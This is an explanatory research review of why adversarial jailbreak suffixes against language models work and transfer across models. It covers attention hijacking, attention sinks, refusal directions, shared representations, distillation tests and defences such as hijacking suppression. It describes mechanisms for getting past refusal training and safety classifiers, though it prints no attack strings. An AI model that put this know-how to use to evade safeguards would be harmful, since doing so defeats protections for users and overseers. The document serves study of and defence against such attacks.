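A token's contribution depends on its attention weight and the transformed vector that the weight multiplies. A token with a large weight can contribute almost nothing if that vector is close to zero. Attention maps, which often illustrate papers on jailbreaks, show only the weights.

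Arditi and colleagues observed crowding out with a single suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. When they added the suffix, the attention heads that normally write most strongly along the refusal direction attended more to the suffix and less to the request.

### Cutting the channel and copying it

Ben-Tov and colleagues first tested which path through the model the suffix depends on. They reran successful attacks while blocking attention from the suffix to the chat-template tokens, a technique called attention knockout, and found that the attacks depended critically on this path.

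The attack fails under this knockout even though each new token of the reply can still attend directly to the suffix. The result therefore shows that the suffix takes effect at a handful of tokens, before the first word of the reply, which is why Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism "shallow". The finding also fits what GCG optimizes, since the search rewards a suffix only for making an affirmative opening likely.

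In the second experiment, the researchers did the reverse. They replaced the internal values at a failed attack's chat-template tokens with those from a successful attack, a technique called activation patching. This could make the failed attack succeed, so the chat-template tokens carry enough of the suffix's effect to change the outcome, even when they follow a suffix that doesn't work.

Together, the two experiments explain universality well. The chat-template tokens are the same for every request, so a suffix that controls what they receive isn't tied to the request it was made for. But this reliance on template tokens makes transfer between models harder to explain, because Gemma, Llama and Qwen use different templates. A suffix optimized to attract the queries of one model's template tokens has to attract quite different queries in another model.

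### Measuring how far a suffix dominates

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed a number for how much of attention's output comes from each part of the prompt. Their dominance score for a group of tokens S, at a given layer and chat-template token, is

D(S) = (c_S · y) / ‖y‖²,

where c_S is the sum of the contributions from the tokens in S. The score measures how far the group's contribution points along the total output, as a fraction of that output. Because the contributions add up to y, the scores of all the parts of a prompt add up to 1.

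A made-up example with one request token and one suffix token shows how the score behaves. Each vector has two coordinates, the second of which represents refusal. The request token's transformed vector is (0, 10), which points entirely toward refusal. The suffix token's vector is (10, 0) in the first two rows, which is unrelated to refusal, and (10, −5) in the last row, which points partly against it.

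| Weights on request and suffix | Request's contribution | Suffix's contribution | Total output | Request's score | Suffix's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | (0, 2) | (8, 0) | (8, 2) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 and 0.8, suffix opposes refusal | (0, 2) | (8, −4) | (8, −2) | −0.06 | 1.06 |

In the second row, for example, the suffix's score is (8 × 8 + 0 × 2) / (8² + 2²) = 64/68, or 0.94. The suffix has displaced part of the request's contribution, so the refusal coordinate has fallen from 5 to 2. In the last row, the suffix also contributes negatively to the refusal coordinate, which makes the total negative. The request's contribution now opposes the total output, so its score is below zero and the suffix's score is above 1.

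The score doesn't measure how the dominant tokens affect refusal. If the suffix's vector were (10, 10), its contribution at a weight of 0.8 would be (8, 8) and its score 0.88, but the refusal coordinate would rise to 10. A long, plainly harmful sentence at the end of a prompt might dominate in this way and make the model refuse more firmly. Attention hijacking can explain a jailbreak only if what replaces the request doesn't promote refusal.

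The model may still be keeping track of the request even when the request has a low score. The suffix tokens come after the request and can attend to it, so they may pass on information about it, and the reply tokens can also attend to it directly. Information about the request must reach the reply by some such route, because a successful attack produces an answer to that particular request.

### Stronger hijackers are more universal

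Ben-Tov and colleagues found that, by this measure, GCG suffixes dominate the chat-template tokens to an abnormal degree. They then compared each suffix's dominance with its universality, the share of the 741 requests on which it worked. The correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B and 0.62 at layer 21 of a Qwen2.5 model.

These correlations are substantial for a single number measured at one layer, but they leave about 70% of the variation between suffixes unexplained on Gemma and about 60% on Qwen. Some suffixes evidently dominate the chat-template tokens without working on many requests. This would make sense if the content of a suffix's contribution matters as well as its size.

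A correlation could also arise because good suffixes do several things at once, of which hijacking is only one. Two interventions make this explanation less likely. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search to reward hijacking, the suffixes became more universal, by a factor of up to five. Attacks also failed more often when they weakened hijacking in the model.

The second intervention is a defence called hijacking suppression. While the model reads the prompt, the defence finds the strongest attention contributions to the chat-template tokens and scales them down. The researchers tested it on three models, using sets of attack prompts that they assembled so that 60% would succeed without the defence. Because they chose that rate, it doesn't measure how often GCG works. The defence cut the success rate to 30% or less, with minimal loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The small loss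 suggests that normal prompts don't rely on such extreme contributions.

The defence also only halved the suffixes' success rate. Those that still succeed may hijack attention in a more diffuse way that the scaling misses, or they may depend on something else. None of the attackers in this test had adapted to the defence.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested an adaptive attacker against a related defence, which strengthens the refusal direction at the point where attention writes into the residual stream. They let the GCG search take account of the direction, layers and strength of the intervention. The adapted suffixes succeeded 5.0% of the time, the same rate as without adaptation, although with samples of this size the true rates could lie between about 2 and 11%. They conclude that the weak point is the detector that switches the defence on. The result suggests that the output of attention is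 a good place to defend, but the defence leaves the suffix's contribution in place, so the experiment doesn't directly test hijacking.

### Attention that leaks away from the request

*Attention Slipping* (2025) describes the same competition in terms of attention to the unsafe request. It reports that this attention gradually declines during jailbreaks, including those that use role-play rather than suffixes. Two existing defences worked to the extent that they restored it. The paper proposes another defence, attention sharpening, which divides the attention scores for the user's prompt by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. This increases the gap between high and low scores.

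Sharpening attention this way should help when the suffix draws weight from the request through many lower-scoring tokens, but not when a suffix token has the highest score. Suppose the relevant request token has a score of 2 and there are ten suffix tokens with a score of 1 each. The request token gets 21% of the weight. Dividing all the scores by 0.5 doubles them and raises its weight to 42%. If there is instead a single suffix token with a score of 3, the same sharpening reduces the request token's weight from 27% to 12%, because sharpening shifts weight towards the highest-scoring token.

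The success of sharpening would therefore suggest that many suffix tokens each take a little attention. Hijacking suppression is based on the assumption that a few contributions are unusually strong. Both accounts can be true, because attention weights and contributions are different quantities and attention heads differ. But "the suffix takes attention from the request" covers more than one mechanism, so two models could both be vulnerable to attention hijacking in this loose sense without being vulnerable to the same strings.

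Crowding out is also limited to parts of the model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds that a successful attack suppresses some attention heads, which is enough for it to work, while other heads still carry the signal that the request is harmful. This agrees with earlier evidence that suffixes disturb the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

### Attention sinks

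Common architecture would better explain transfer if suffixes exploited a specific attention pattern that all transformers develop. One possible pattern is that language models give certain tokens, called attention sinks, far more attention than their meaning warrants. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that sinks on the first token occur universally in language models that generate text one token at a time, across many kinds of input and even in small models.

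MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* attributes attention sinks to the softmax. The weights in a head must add up to 1 even when none of the earlier tokens is useful, so the leftover weight has to go somewhere. Models come to rely on the tokens that receive it, which are the sinks. When software deleted the oldest tokens of a long conversation to save memory, including the sinks, the models produced gibberish. Keeping the first four tokens was enough to prevent this.

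The first token comes before anything the user writes, so a suffix cannot exploit it. But *Attention Sinks*, a study of what these tokens do, distinguishes it from other sinks, such as punctuation marks, that depend on the prompt. It finds that a sink tags the tokens that attend to it by adding a similar vector to each.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Increasing the influence of those sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and reducing it lowered attack success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 276% rise would take a success rate of 10% to about 38%.

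The sinks in suffixes seem to do more than hold unused attention. A sink that did only that could crowd out the request but would add little of its own. According to the paper, the sinks in suffixes also cause changes along the refusal direction that accumulate from layer to layer and gradually suppress that direction in the residual stream. This corresponds to the last row of the table in the made-up case above, where the suffix dominates and also opposes refusal.

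This connects the attention view to the refusal-direction view. The suffix affects the chat-template tokens through attention hijacking, and the suffix push is the resulting change in their activations along the refusal direction.

The sink results hold for several models and several methods of producing suffixes, which suggests that suffixes for different models exploit the same kind of weakness. They don't show that the same suffix exploits it in two models. A token becomes a sink because its key fits the queries of later tokens, and each model learns its own queries and keys. Punctuation may become a sink in most models, while a word fragment in the middle of a suffix may become one in only a single model. An experiment could test this by recording which suffix tokens become sinks in the source and target models, then measuring whether transfer depends on how much the two sets overlap.

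### The signal may form before attention carries it

Attention moves information that has to be produced first. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, also presented at ICML in 2026, investigates where that information originates. It studies four safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe and don't write replies. All four belong to the family of BERT, an early transformer from Google that reads text in both directions.

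The researchers attacked the classifiers with GCG and used patching to find which internal values carried the effect. They found the same two stages in all four classifiers. First, the adversarial signal forms in the early feed-forward blocks at the suffix tokens. Attention then carries it to the rest of the text through the keys at those tokens. Separately optimized attacks converged on a small set of neurons (individual units of the feed-forward blocks), and the researchers could work out what these neurons respond to.

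They used those interpretations to write adversarial examples that a person can read, building them from the features that the neurons detect. The examples also worked on NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times as large. This is one of the few results in this literature that connect an internal mechanism to transfer between models, and the mechanism is not attention. The examples presumably transferred because the larger monitors relied on similar unreliable cues, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed for image classifiers.

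It is uncertain how much of this applies to chat models. In BERT, the suffix can alter the vectors of the tokens before it, so an attack can corrupt the classifier's representation of the harmful text itself. In a chat model, the suffix can only affect later tokens, which are those of the chat template and the reply. A classifier also has no refusal to suppress and no affirmative opening to produce. The first stage could still be common to both. The keys and transformed vectors of the suffix tokens are computed from the residual stream, which earlier feed-forward blocks have already changed, so a suffix may dominate attention in a chat model because of features that formed several layers earlier.

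Another study of classifiers, *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), locates the weakness in attention. It attacked toxicity classifiers on six combinations of model and dataset by altering the text instead of adding a suffix. The researchers used activation patching to identify a set of attention heads as the bottleneck. When they switched those heads off, the classifiers did better on the attacked texts and about as well as before on normal ones.

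The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If a signal forms in the feed-forward blocks and a few attention heads carry it onward, removing those heads will stop the signal even though they didn't produce it. Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout has the same limitation. It identifies a path that the attack needs, but not where the effect originates or whether the origin is the same in another model.

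### Does hijacking explain transfer between models?

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured universality within each model, so their correlations of 0.55 and 0.62 concern how well suffixes work on other requests to the same model. They found hijacking in more than one model, but they didn't test whether suffixes that hijack attention more strongly on the source model are more likely to work on a target model.

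*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* gives some support to the idea that what makes a suffix universal also makes it transfer. Of 50 suffixes produced on Llama 2, each for a single request, the best worked on 92% of all the paper's harmful requests on that model. Some of the 50 also worked across requests on other models. But finding both properties in one batch doesn't establish that the more universal suffixes are the ones that transfer, and the results are for the best suffixes, which look better than the average. The 2023 results for Vicuna and Claude 2 also show that a suffix can work on new requests without working on other models.

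More direct evidence comes from *AttnGCG* (2024), an attack that uses the model's attention scores to guide its search. The paper reports better transfer than ordinary GCG to models released before late January 2024, but unsatisfactory transfer to the newest models of the time, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5. An improved attack could transfer better for many reasons, so the gain would be more convincing with measurements of attention inside the target models, which are unavailable for closed models.

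A study of open models could fill this gap by measuring each suffix's dominance in the source model, its dominance in the target model and its success on the target. If the attention view is right, suffixes that dominate the source's chat-template tokens should also tend to dominate the target's, and those that do should succeed on the target more often. If dominance in the source predicts success on the target only when the two models are closely related, the explanation lies in what related models share rather than in attention mechanisms common to transformers.

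Attention is common to all transformers, so its presence can't explain why suffixes transfer to some models much better than others. In the 2026 prompt-injection tests, for example, strings from a small Qwen model worked far more often within the Qwen family than on GPT-5. The view could allow for this by adding that the strength of hijacking varies, because models differ in their templates, their keys and queries, or how much evidence of harm triggers a refusal. But then those differences would explain why some targets resist, and the shared architecture would be only a precondition that all targets meet.

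Models without attention could test whether transfer depends on attention at all. Falcon-Mamba, one of the models in which Bosco and Srinivasan mapped refusal directions, has no softmax through which a suffix could draw attention away from other tokens. If suffixes found on transformers transferred to it about as well as they do to a comparable transformer, the cause would have to be something that both kinds of model learn from text. If the suffixes failed on it while other jailbreaks still worked, the case for attention as the cause would be much stronger.

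## The view that models are vulnerable together because they represent text alike

If transfer comes from something models learn from text, the cause may have little to do with safety training. Angell and colleagues propose that jailbreaks exploit flaws in a model's contextual representations, the vectors it computes for each token from that token and the ones before it. Models that represent text alike would share many of these flaws, so a prompt that exploits one in the source model would also exploit it in the target.

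This view attributes the models' shared weakness to how they represent all text, including harmless text, whereas the refusal-direction view attributes it to how they refuse. If this view is right, better safety training would leave the weakness in place. Angell and colleagues accept this consequence and recommend separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs.

Angell, Brinkmann and He's *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) makes a causal claim in its title. The title of the original 2025 version claimed only that jailbreak strength and model similarity "predict" transfer. The evidence that they predict it comes from 20 models, while the causal claim rests on an experiment on three pairs.

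### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Angell and colleagues draw on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, to explain why separately trained models would represent text alike. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or modality (text or images, for example). A photograph and its caption both come from the same scene, so models that predict images well and models that predict text well have to capture some of the same facts.

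The hypothesis suggests that models' flaws converge as the models improve, so jailbreak suffixes should transfer more easily between capable models. Suffixes optimized on a small Qwen model had low success rates on GPT-5, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a small model may not have converged with a large one and the two also had different safety training.

More recent work has weakened the evidence for the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had found that better language models were more like image models in which items they placed close together, using a set of 1,024 captioned images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison to as many as a million items and found that this trend weakened as the set grew. Another critique, described in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that a model's size can inflate similarity scores, and that models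 are increasingly alike in which items they place close together but not in the distances between them. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only with the measure that Huh and colleagues used, which counts common neighbours.

Angell and colleagues use a version of that measure. Their argument requires that some pairs of models represent text more similarly than others, and that the more similar pairs are vulnerable to more of the same jailbreaks. It doesn't require all capable models to be converging.

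### Counting common neighbours

The measure compares neighbourhoods, not coordinates. Angell and colleagues ran each model on the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the last chat-template token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every instruction, they found the k others whose vectors were closest in ordinary straight-line distance, with k set to 100. Each instruction then has k links, one to each of its neighbours. If G is the set of links in one model and G′ the set in the other,

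similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

which is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has.

The following made-up example uses four prompts and one neighbour for each. For simplicity, each model represents a prompt as a single number.

| Prompt | Position in model 1 | Nearest neighbour | Position in model 2 | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
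| Pasta recipe | 0 | Cake recipe | 0 | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | 1 | Pasta recipe | 1 | Pasta recipe |
| Limerick | 5 | Sonnet | 3 | Cake recipe |
| Sonnet | 6 | Limerick | 6 | Limerick |

Each model has four links, three of which appear in both. That makes 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines the original measure as the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common, which would be 3/4 here. If that share is s, the score of Angell and colleagues is s/(2 − s), so numbers from the two versions are not directly comparable.

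Multiplying all of model 2's positions by ten, or reversing their signs, would change none of the links. The measure therefore works for models that number their coordinates differently or have different numbers of them, which was the obstacle to comparing refusal directions. However, it can also miss large changes in distance. Moving the sonnet in model 2 from 6 to 60 would leave the similarity at 0.6, although the sonnet would then be far from everything else.

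The measure is also fairly coarse. It uses the 100 nearest of 10,000 instructions, or 1%, about the same proportion as the original comparison, which used 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. Two models can agree at this level partly because both put recipes near recipes and poems near poems. It is unclear whether we can infer much from such agreement about how the models process an unreadable suffix.

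Angell and colleagues measured how similarly models represent harmless instructions, so that the measure wouldn't depend on how the models refuse. At a talk on the work (Angell, 2026), a listener objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training but refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts are the harder test, so a correlation between similarity and transfer is more impressive there. He also accepted that one could construct counterexamples.

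The listener's case shows that similarity on harmless text doesn't guarantee transfer. A jailbreak may succeed on the model without refusal training only because that model would have answered anyway, and fail on the trained one. The experiment included no such pair because all 20 models had safety training. The view may therefore hold only among models with roughly comparable safeguards.

### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

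The observational study covered 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They ran every prompt on every model and recorded its strength (mean score) and success (highest score).

They then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target), using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that every prompt that succeeded had a higher strength than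 every prompt that failed.

Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target. Of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher strength in three (all but 0.4 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75.

A high AUROC means that prompts rank similarly on two models, even if one model is much harder to jailbreak. It doesn't measure how often jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts succeeded on a target, and they were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1, although hundreds of other prompts could have worked on the source and failed on the target.

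Some of that agreement may come from the mix of jailbreak strategies. In the revised paper, persona-style jailbreaks, which are written in ordinary language, transfer far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. If role-play works better than ciphers on nearly every model, a jailbreak's strength on one model will help predict its success on another even if the two models share no specific flaws. Computing the AUROC separately for each strategy would remove this effect.

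The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, because each model can be the source or the target. But similarity is the same in both directions, and Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions, so the study has only 190 distinct data points. These points aren't independent, because each model appears in 19 of them.

No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In his talk, Angell called the relationship a loose correlation and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Common ancestry is one candidate, because pairs from the same family were generally more similar than pairs from different families.

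The dissimilar pairs with good transfer count against the strong version of the view, which says that common representations are the only source of transfer. Either something else can also make jailbreaks transfer, or the models resemble each other in a way that the measure misses. The study fits better with a weaker claim, that similar representations are enough for transfer among safety-trained models but aren't necessary.

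Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship was tighter and roughly linear. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale, in line with the Platonic hypothesis. But only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, four of which are between models from the same family, so a few closely related models could account for much of the trend.

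Angell and colleagues interpret the difference between personas and ciphers as support for their view. They argue that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, whereas cipher attacks depend on the quirks of individual models. A simpler explanation is that a cipher attack works only if the target can decode it. Angell gave the example of a request with its vowels removed, which a model may misunderstand and answer uselessly. The attack then fails because the model can't decode the request, so the failure is weak evidence about whether models share flaws.

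### Distillation as a causal test

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity and see whether transfer also increased. They used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. The student was the source of the jailbreaks, and the teacher was the target.

The training data contained the teacher's answers to harmless instructions but none of its answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks. It also contained refusals that the student had produced before this training. Angell explained in his talk that the refusals were needed because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone destroyed the student's safety training.

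| Teacher (target) | Student (source) | Gain in neighbourhood similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

For the Gemma–Qwen pair, the rise from 0.28 to 0.42 means the share of neighbours in common grew from about 44% to 59%. These gains are large, since few pairs in the observational study scored above 0.5.

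Transfer also increased for all three pairs. Angell and colleagues selected the prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average was higher after distillation at every threshold they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. Suffixes optimized on the distilled students also transferred to the teachers better than those optimized on the original students.

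For the fixed set of prompts, measured transfer can rise without any prompt becoming more effective on the teacher. Distillation changes only the student, which changes which prompts count as strong on the student. Suppose four prompts are strong on the original student, and their scores on the teacher are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Measured transfer is 0.5. If the distilled student refuses the last two, only the first two still count, and measured transfer rises to 1.

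In this part of the experiment, "increased transfer" means that the student's weaknesses now match the teacher's more closely. The view predicts this, but it would also happen if the student had only learned to refuse more of what the teacher refuses.

Angell described such a case in his talk. Before distillation, one role-play jailbreak, which casts the model as an amoral character, had a strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation from Llama, Qwen began to refuse it, even though the training data included none of Llama's refusals. Angell reported the effect for this jailbreak only and warned against drawing broad conclusions from it.

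Training on its own refusals may also have made the student stricter in general, so that only unusually strong jailbreaks still worked on it. Strong jailbreaks tend to transfer better to any target, which could explain the increased transfer. One test would be to train the same student on the same refusals together with harmless answers from an unrelated model. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, similarity to that teacher would not be the cause. When an audience member asked whether the student's extra robustness came from the teacher or from fine-tuning itself, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

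### Did the representations or the behaviour matter?

Even if the increase in transfer does depend on the teacher, distillation can't show that similar representations caused it. The training rewards the student for producing the teacher's answers, and its internal vectors change as a by-product. The student therefore becomes more like the teacher in both behaviour and representations, and either similarity could have caused the increase. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves that one can occur without the other, in a simple case where two networks give the same outputs through different representations.

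Training only on harmless answers doesn't rule out the behavioural explanation, because such answers can pass on more than their content. In research on "subliminal learning", a model instructed to love owls generated lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Angell compared this with his own experiment. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect for unwanted behaviour, by altering the activations of two teacher models and then training students only on harmless data. If a student can pick up a teacher's dispositions this way, it may also pick up the teacher's tendency to comply with particular jailbreaks.

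Angell answered that something in the contextual representations carries both safety and vulnerabilities from teacher to student. He acknowledged that the team had not used more sophisticated methods to look for the mechanism. A more direct test would train the student to arrange its representations of harmless prompts as the teacher does while keeping the student's answers fixed. If transfer still increased, the case that similar representations cause it would be much stronger.

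Distillation within a model family might also help test this view. When Angell and colleagues distilled a Llama model into a smaller one, the two models' neighbourhood similarity barely changed, probably because they were already so similar. If suffixes still transferred better between such a pair after distillation, something other than neighbourhood similarity would have to explain the increase.

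The timing of the changes also fits the view poorly. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, whereas transfer kept rising. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That explanation is reasonable, particularly as Sudakov and colleagues found that layers in different models don't correspond one to one. But it also means that the similarity score is at best a partial measure of whatever drives transfer.

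In the observational study, Angell and colleagues used the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models. They did not experiment much with other ways of measuring similarity. Angell said he wouldn't call any one choice better than another, but the criticism of the Platonic hypothesis suggests that the choice can affect the result.

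### How much of this applies to suffixes?

Only two of the 33 strategies in the main study use GCG suffixes, and they account for 626 of the 10,329 prompts, or about 6%. The other strategies include role-play, appeals to authority, ciphers and requests for a particular format. Even if similarity did not predict suffix transfer at all, the overall result could look much the same.

The study also differs from the usual transfer experiment, which optimizes a prompt on the source model. Angell and colleagues took their prompts from a fixed collection, and their "source" is the model on which they measured a prompt's strength. Their results show that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same prompts, but not how well a suffix transfers after a search has fitted it to one model.

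The distillation experiment is the most relevant evidence here because it includes suffixes optimized on the source. Unlike the fixed prompts, these suffixes were different before and after distillation, so a higher average score on the teacher may come from suffixes that work better on it. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one type of optimized attack, on three pairs of models and with one training set-up. All their models were transformers, so the experiment can't separate this view from the idea that suffixes exploit attention.

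Angell suggested in his talk that researchers have failed to find a single mechanism behind jailbreaks because there are several vulnerabilities. He presented similarity as a general factor that affects transfer, but accepted the refusal-direction account for GCG suffixes. He also said that suffixes are less successful than persona attacks and transfer less well than the original 2023 paper claimed.

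Superposition, which Angell mentioned as a possible explanation for suffixes, could connect the two accounts. A model represents more features of text than its vectors have coordinates, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), and three features unrelated to refusal each add (−0.3, 0.95) to the residual stream. A suffix that activates all three lowers the projection on the refusal direction by 0.9, even though none of its tokens has a meaning related to refusal.

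This would explain why a string of apparent nonsense can suppress refusal. It would also explain transfer if the same features overlapped with refusal in both models, and models that represent text alike might share more of these overlaps. But the neighbourhood measure is poorly suited to detecting them. The effect depends on the sizes of small overlaps between particular directions, and two models can give every harmless prompt the same neighbours while differing in those overlaps. To test the idea, researchers would need to identify the features that a successful suffix activates in the source model, then check whether the corresponding features also oppose refusal in the target.

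## The view that similar input-output behaviour is enough for transfer

A suffix reaches the target model as text, so it transfers if the target responds to that text as the source model did, even if the two models compute different internal vectors. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that networks trained on similar data for similar objectives learn similar functions from input to output, even if they arrange their internal representations differently. An attack on the input then affects all of them in much the same way, but an attack that directly alters one model's internal vectors should work on another model only if the two models' vectors happen to line up.

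This view does not require the models to share a refusal direction, attention pattern or arrangement of neighbours. It also covers why jailbreaks hidden in images mostly fail to transfer, which the other explanations were not designed to address. The difficulty is that two models can respond alike to everything people normally write and still respond differently to a nonsense string.

### Fragile features in image classifiers

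The idea has an ancestor in research on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is also robust if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker may make to the image:

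E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Some features are useful but not robust. They predict the label well in ordinary images, but a change that no person would notice can reverse them. Classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so they use these features along with the robust ones. Two classifiers trained on similar images are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will then fool both.

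To show that such features are real patterns in the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled to people. For example, they would change a picture of a dog imperceptibly so that a standard classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. In one version they chose the false class at random. In another they always replaced a given class with the same false one, so a classifier that relied on what people can see in the pictures would get the ordinary ones wrong.

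| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered toward a fixed false class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The bottom row is the stronger evidence because a later comment by Goh showed that a little visible information can leak into the random version, but in the fixed version visible information only lowers accuracy.

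Ilyas and colleagues then connected this to transfer. They had used a network called ResNet-50 to make the fixed version, and they trained five kinds of network on it. The kinds that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five is a small sample, but the result supports this theory in particular, because a network can learn from these pictures only by picking up the features that ResNet-50 used. Ilyas and colleagues also cite a converse result by Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn from them.

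Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features were useful for ordinary classification but much less so for other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. If they are right, two models need matching training objectives as well as similar data to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Language models meet this condition better than image models do, since nearly all of them first learn to predict the next token.

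### Two networks with the same function

Gupta and colleagues make their distinction precise with a small proof. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and takes a weighted sum of its coordinates:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose one network computes its output as wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a vector of weights. A second network uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes x, both outputs change by the same amount.

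Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation. The original network's output then changes by w · δ and the other network's by w · (Qδ), and these changes are generally different.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows both kinds of attack. Each model outputs a refusal score and refuses when the score is above 2. Model 1 has weights (1, 0). If Q is a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation, model 2 has weights (0, −1).

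| Attack | Vector in model 1 | Score | Vector in model 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | (1, −3) | 3 |
| Suffix added to the text | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (−2, 0) added to the vector | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −3) | 3 |

The suffix and the added vector have the same effect on model 1, but only the suffix works on model 2, which computes its own vector from the altered text. The added vector fails there because it changes a coordinate that model 2 does not use for refusal.

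For an attack vector of limited length, the most effective choice lies along w. Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the effect of that vector on the target divided by its effect on the source. When Q is a rotation or reflection, the ratio is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, which is 0 in this example. If Q is random, the ratio is positive or negative with equal probability, and its average size in H dimensions is about

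√(2 / (πH)).

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have vectors with 4,096 coordinates. The formula then gives √(2 / (3.14 × 4,096)), or about 0.012. The target feels about 1.2% of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction. By another bound in the paper, the probability of keeping even a tenth of the effect is less than 3 in a billion. (Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions. By their own formula the average falls only with the square root, and it is the probability of strong transfer that falls exponentially.)

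Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that two trained models do not differ by a random rotation. The calculation still explains why moving a refusal direction between models requires a fitted map, which takes the place of Q⁻¹.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on vectors

The simplest experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data, differing only in random seed. Gupta and colleagues optimized perturbations that made pictures of one class look like another. Perturbations applied to the picture worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly worse, while those applied to the vectors at an intermediate layer mostly failed to transfer. Perturbations at the earliest layer they tried occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

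The proof's assumptions come closest to holding here, because ten classifiers trained in the same way on the same pictures should compute nearly the same function. This case shows that models with mismatched coordinates can still behave alike, but it can't show how closely the behaviour of models from different companies matches.

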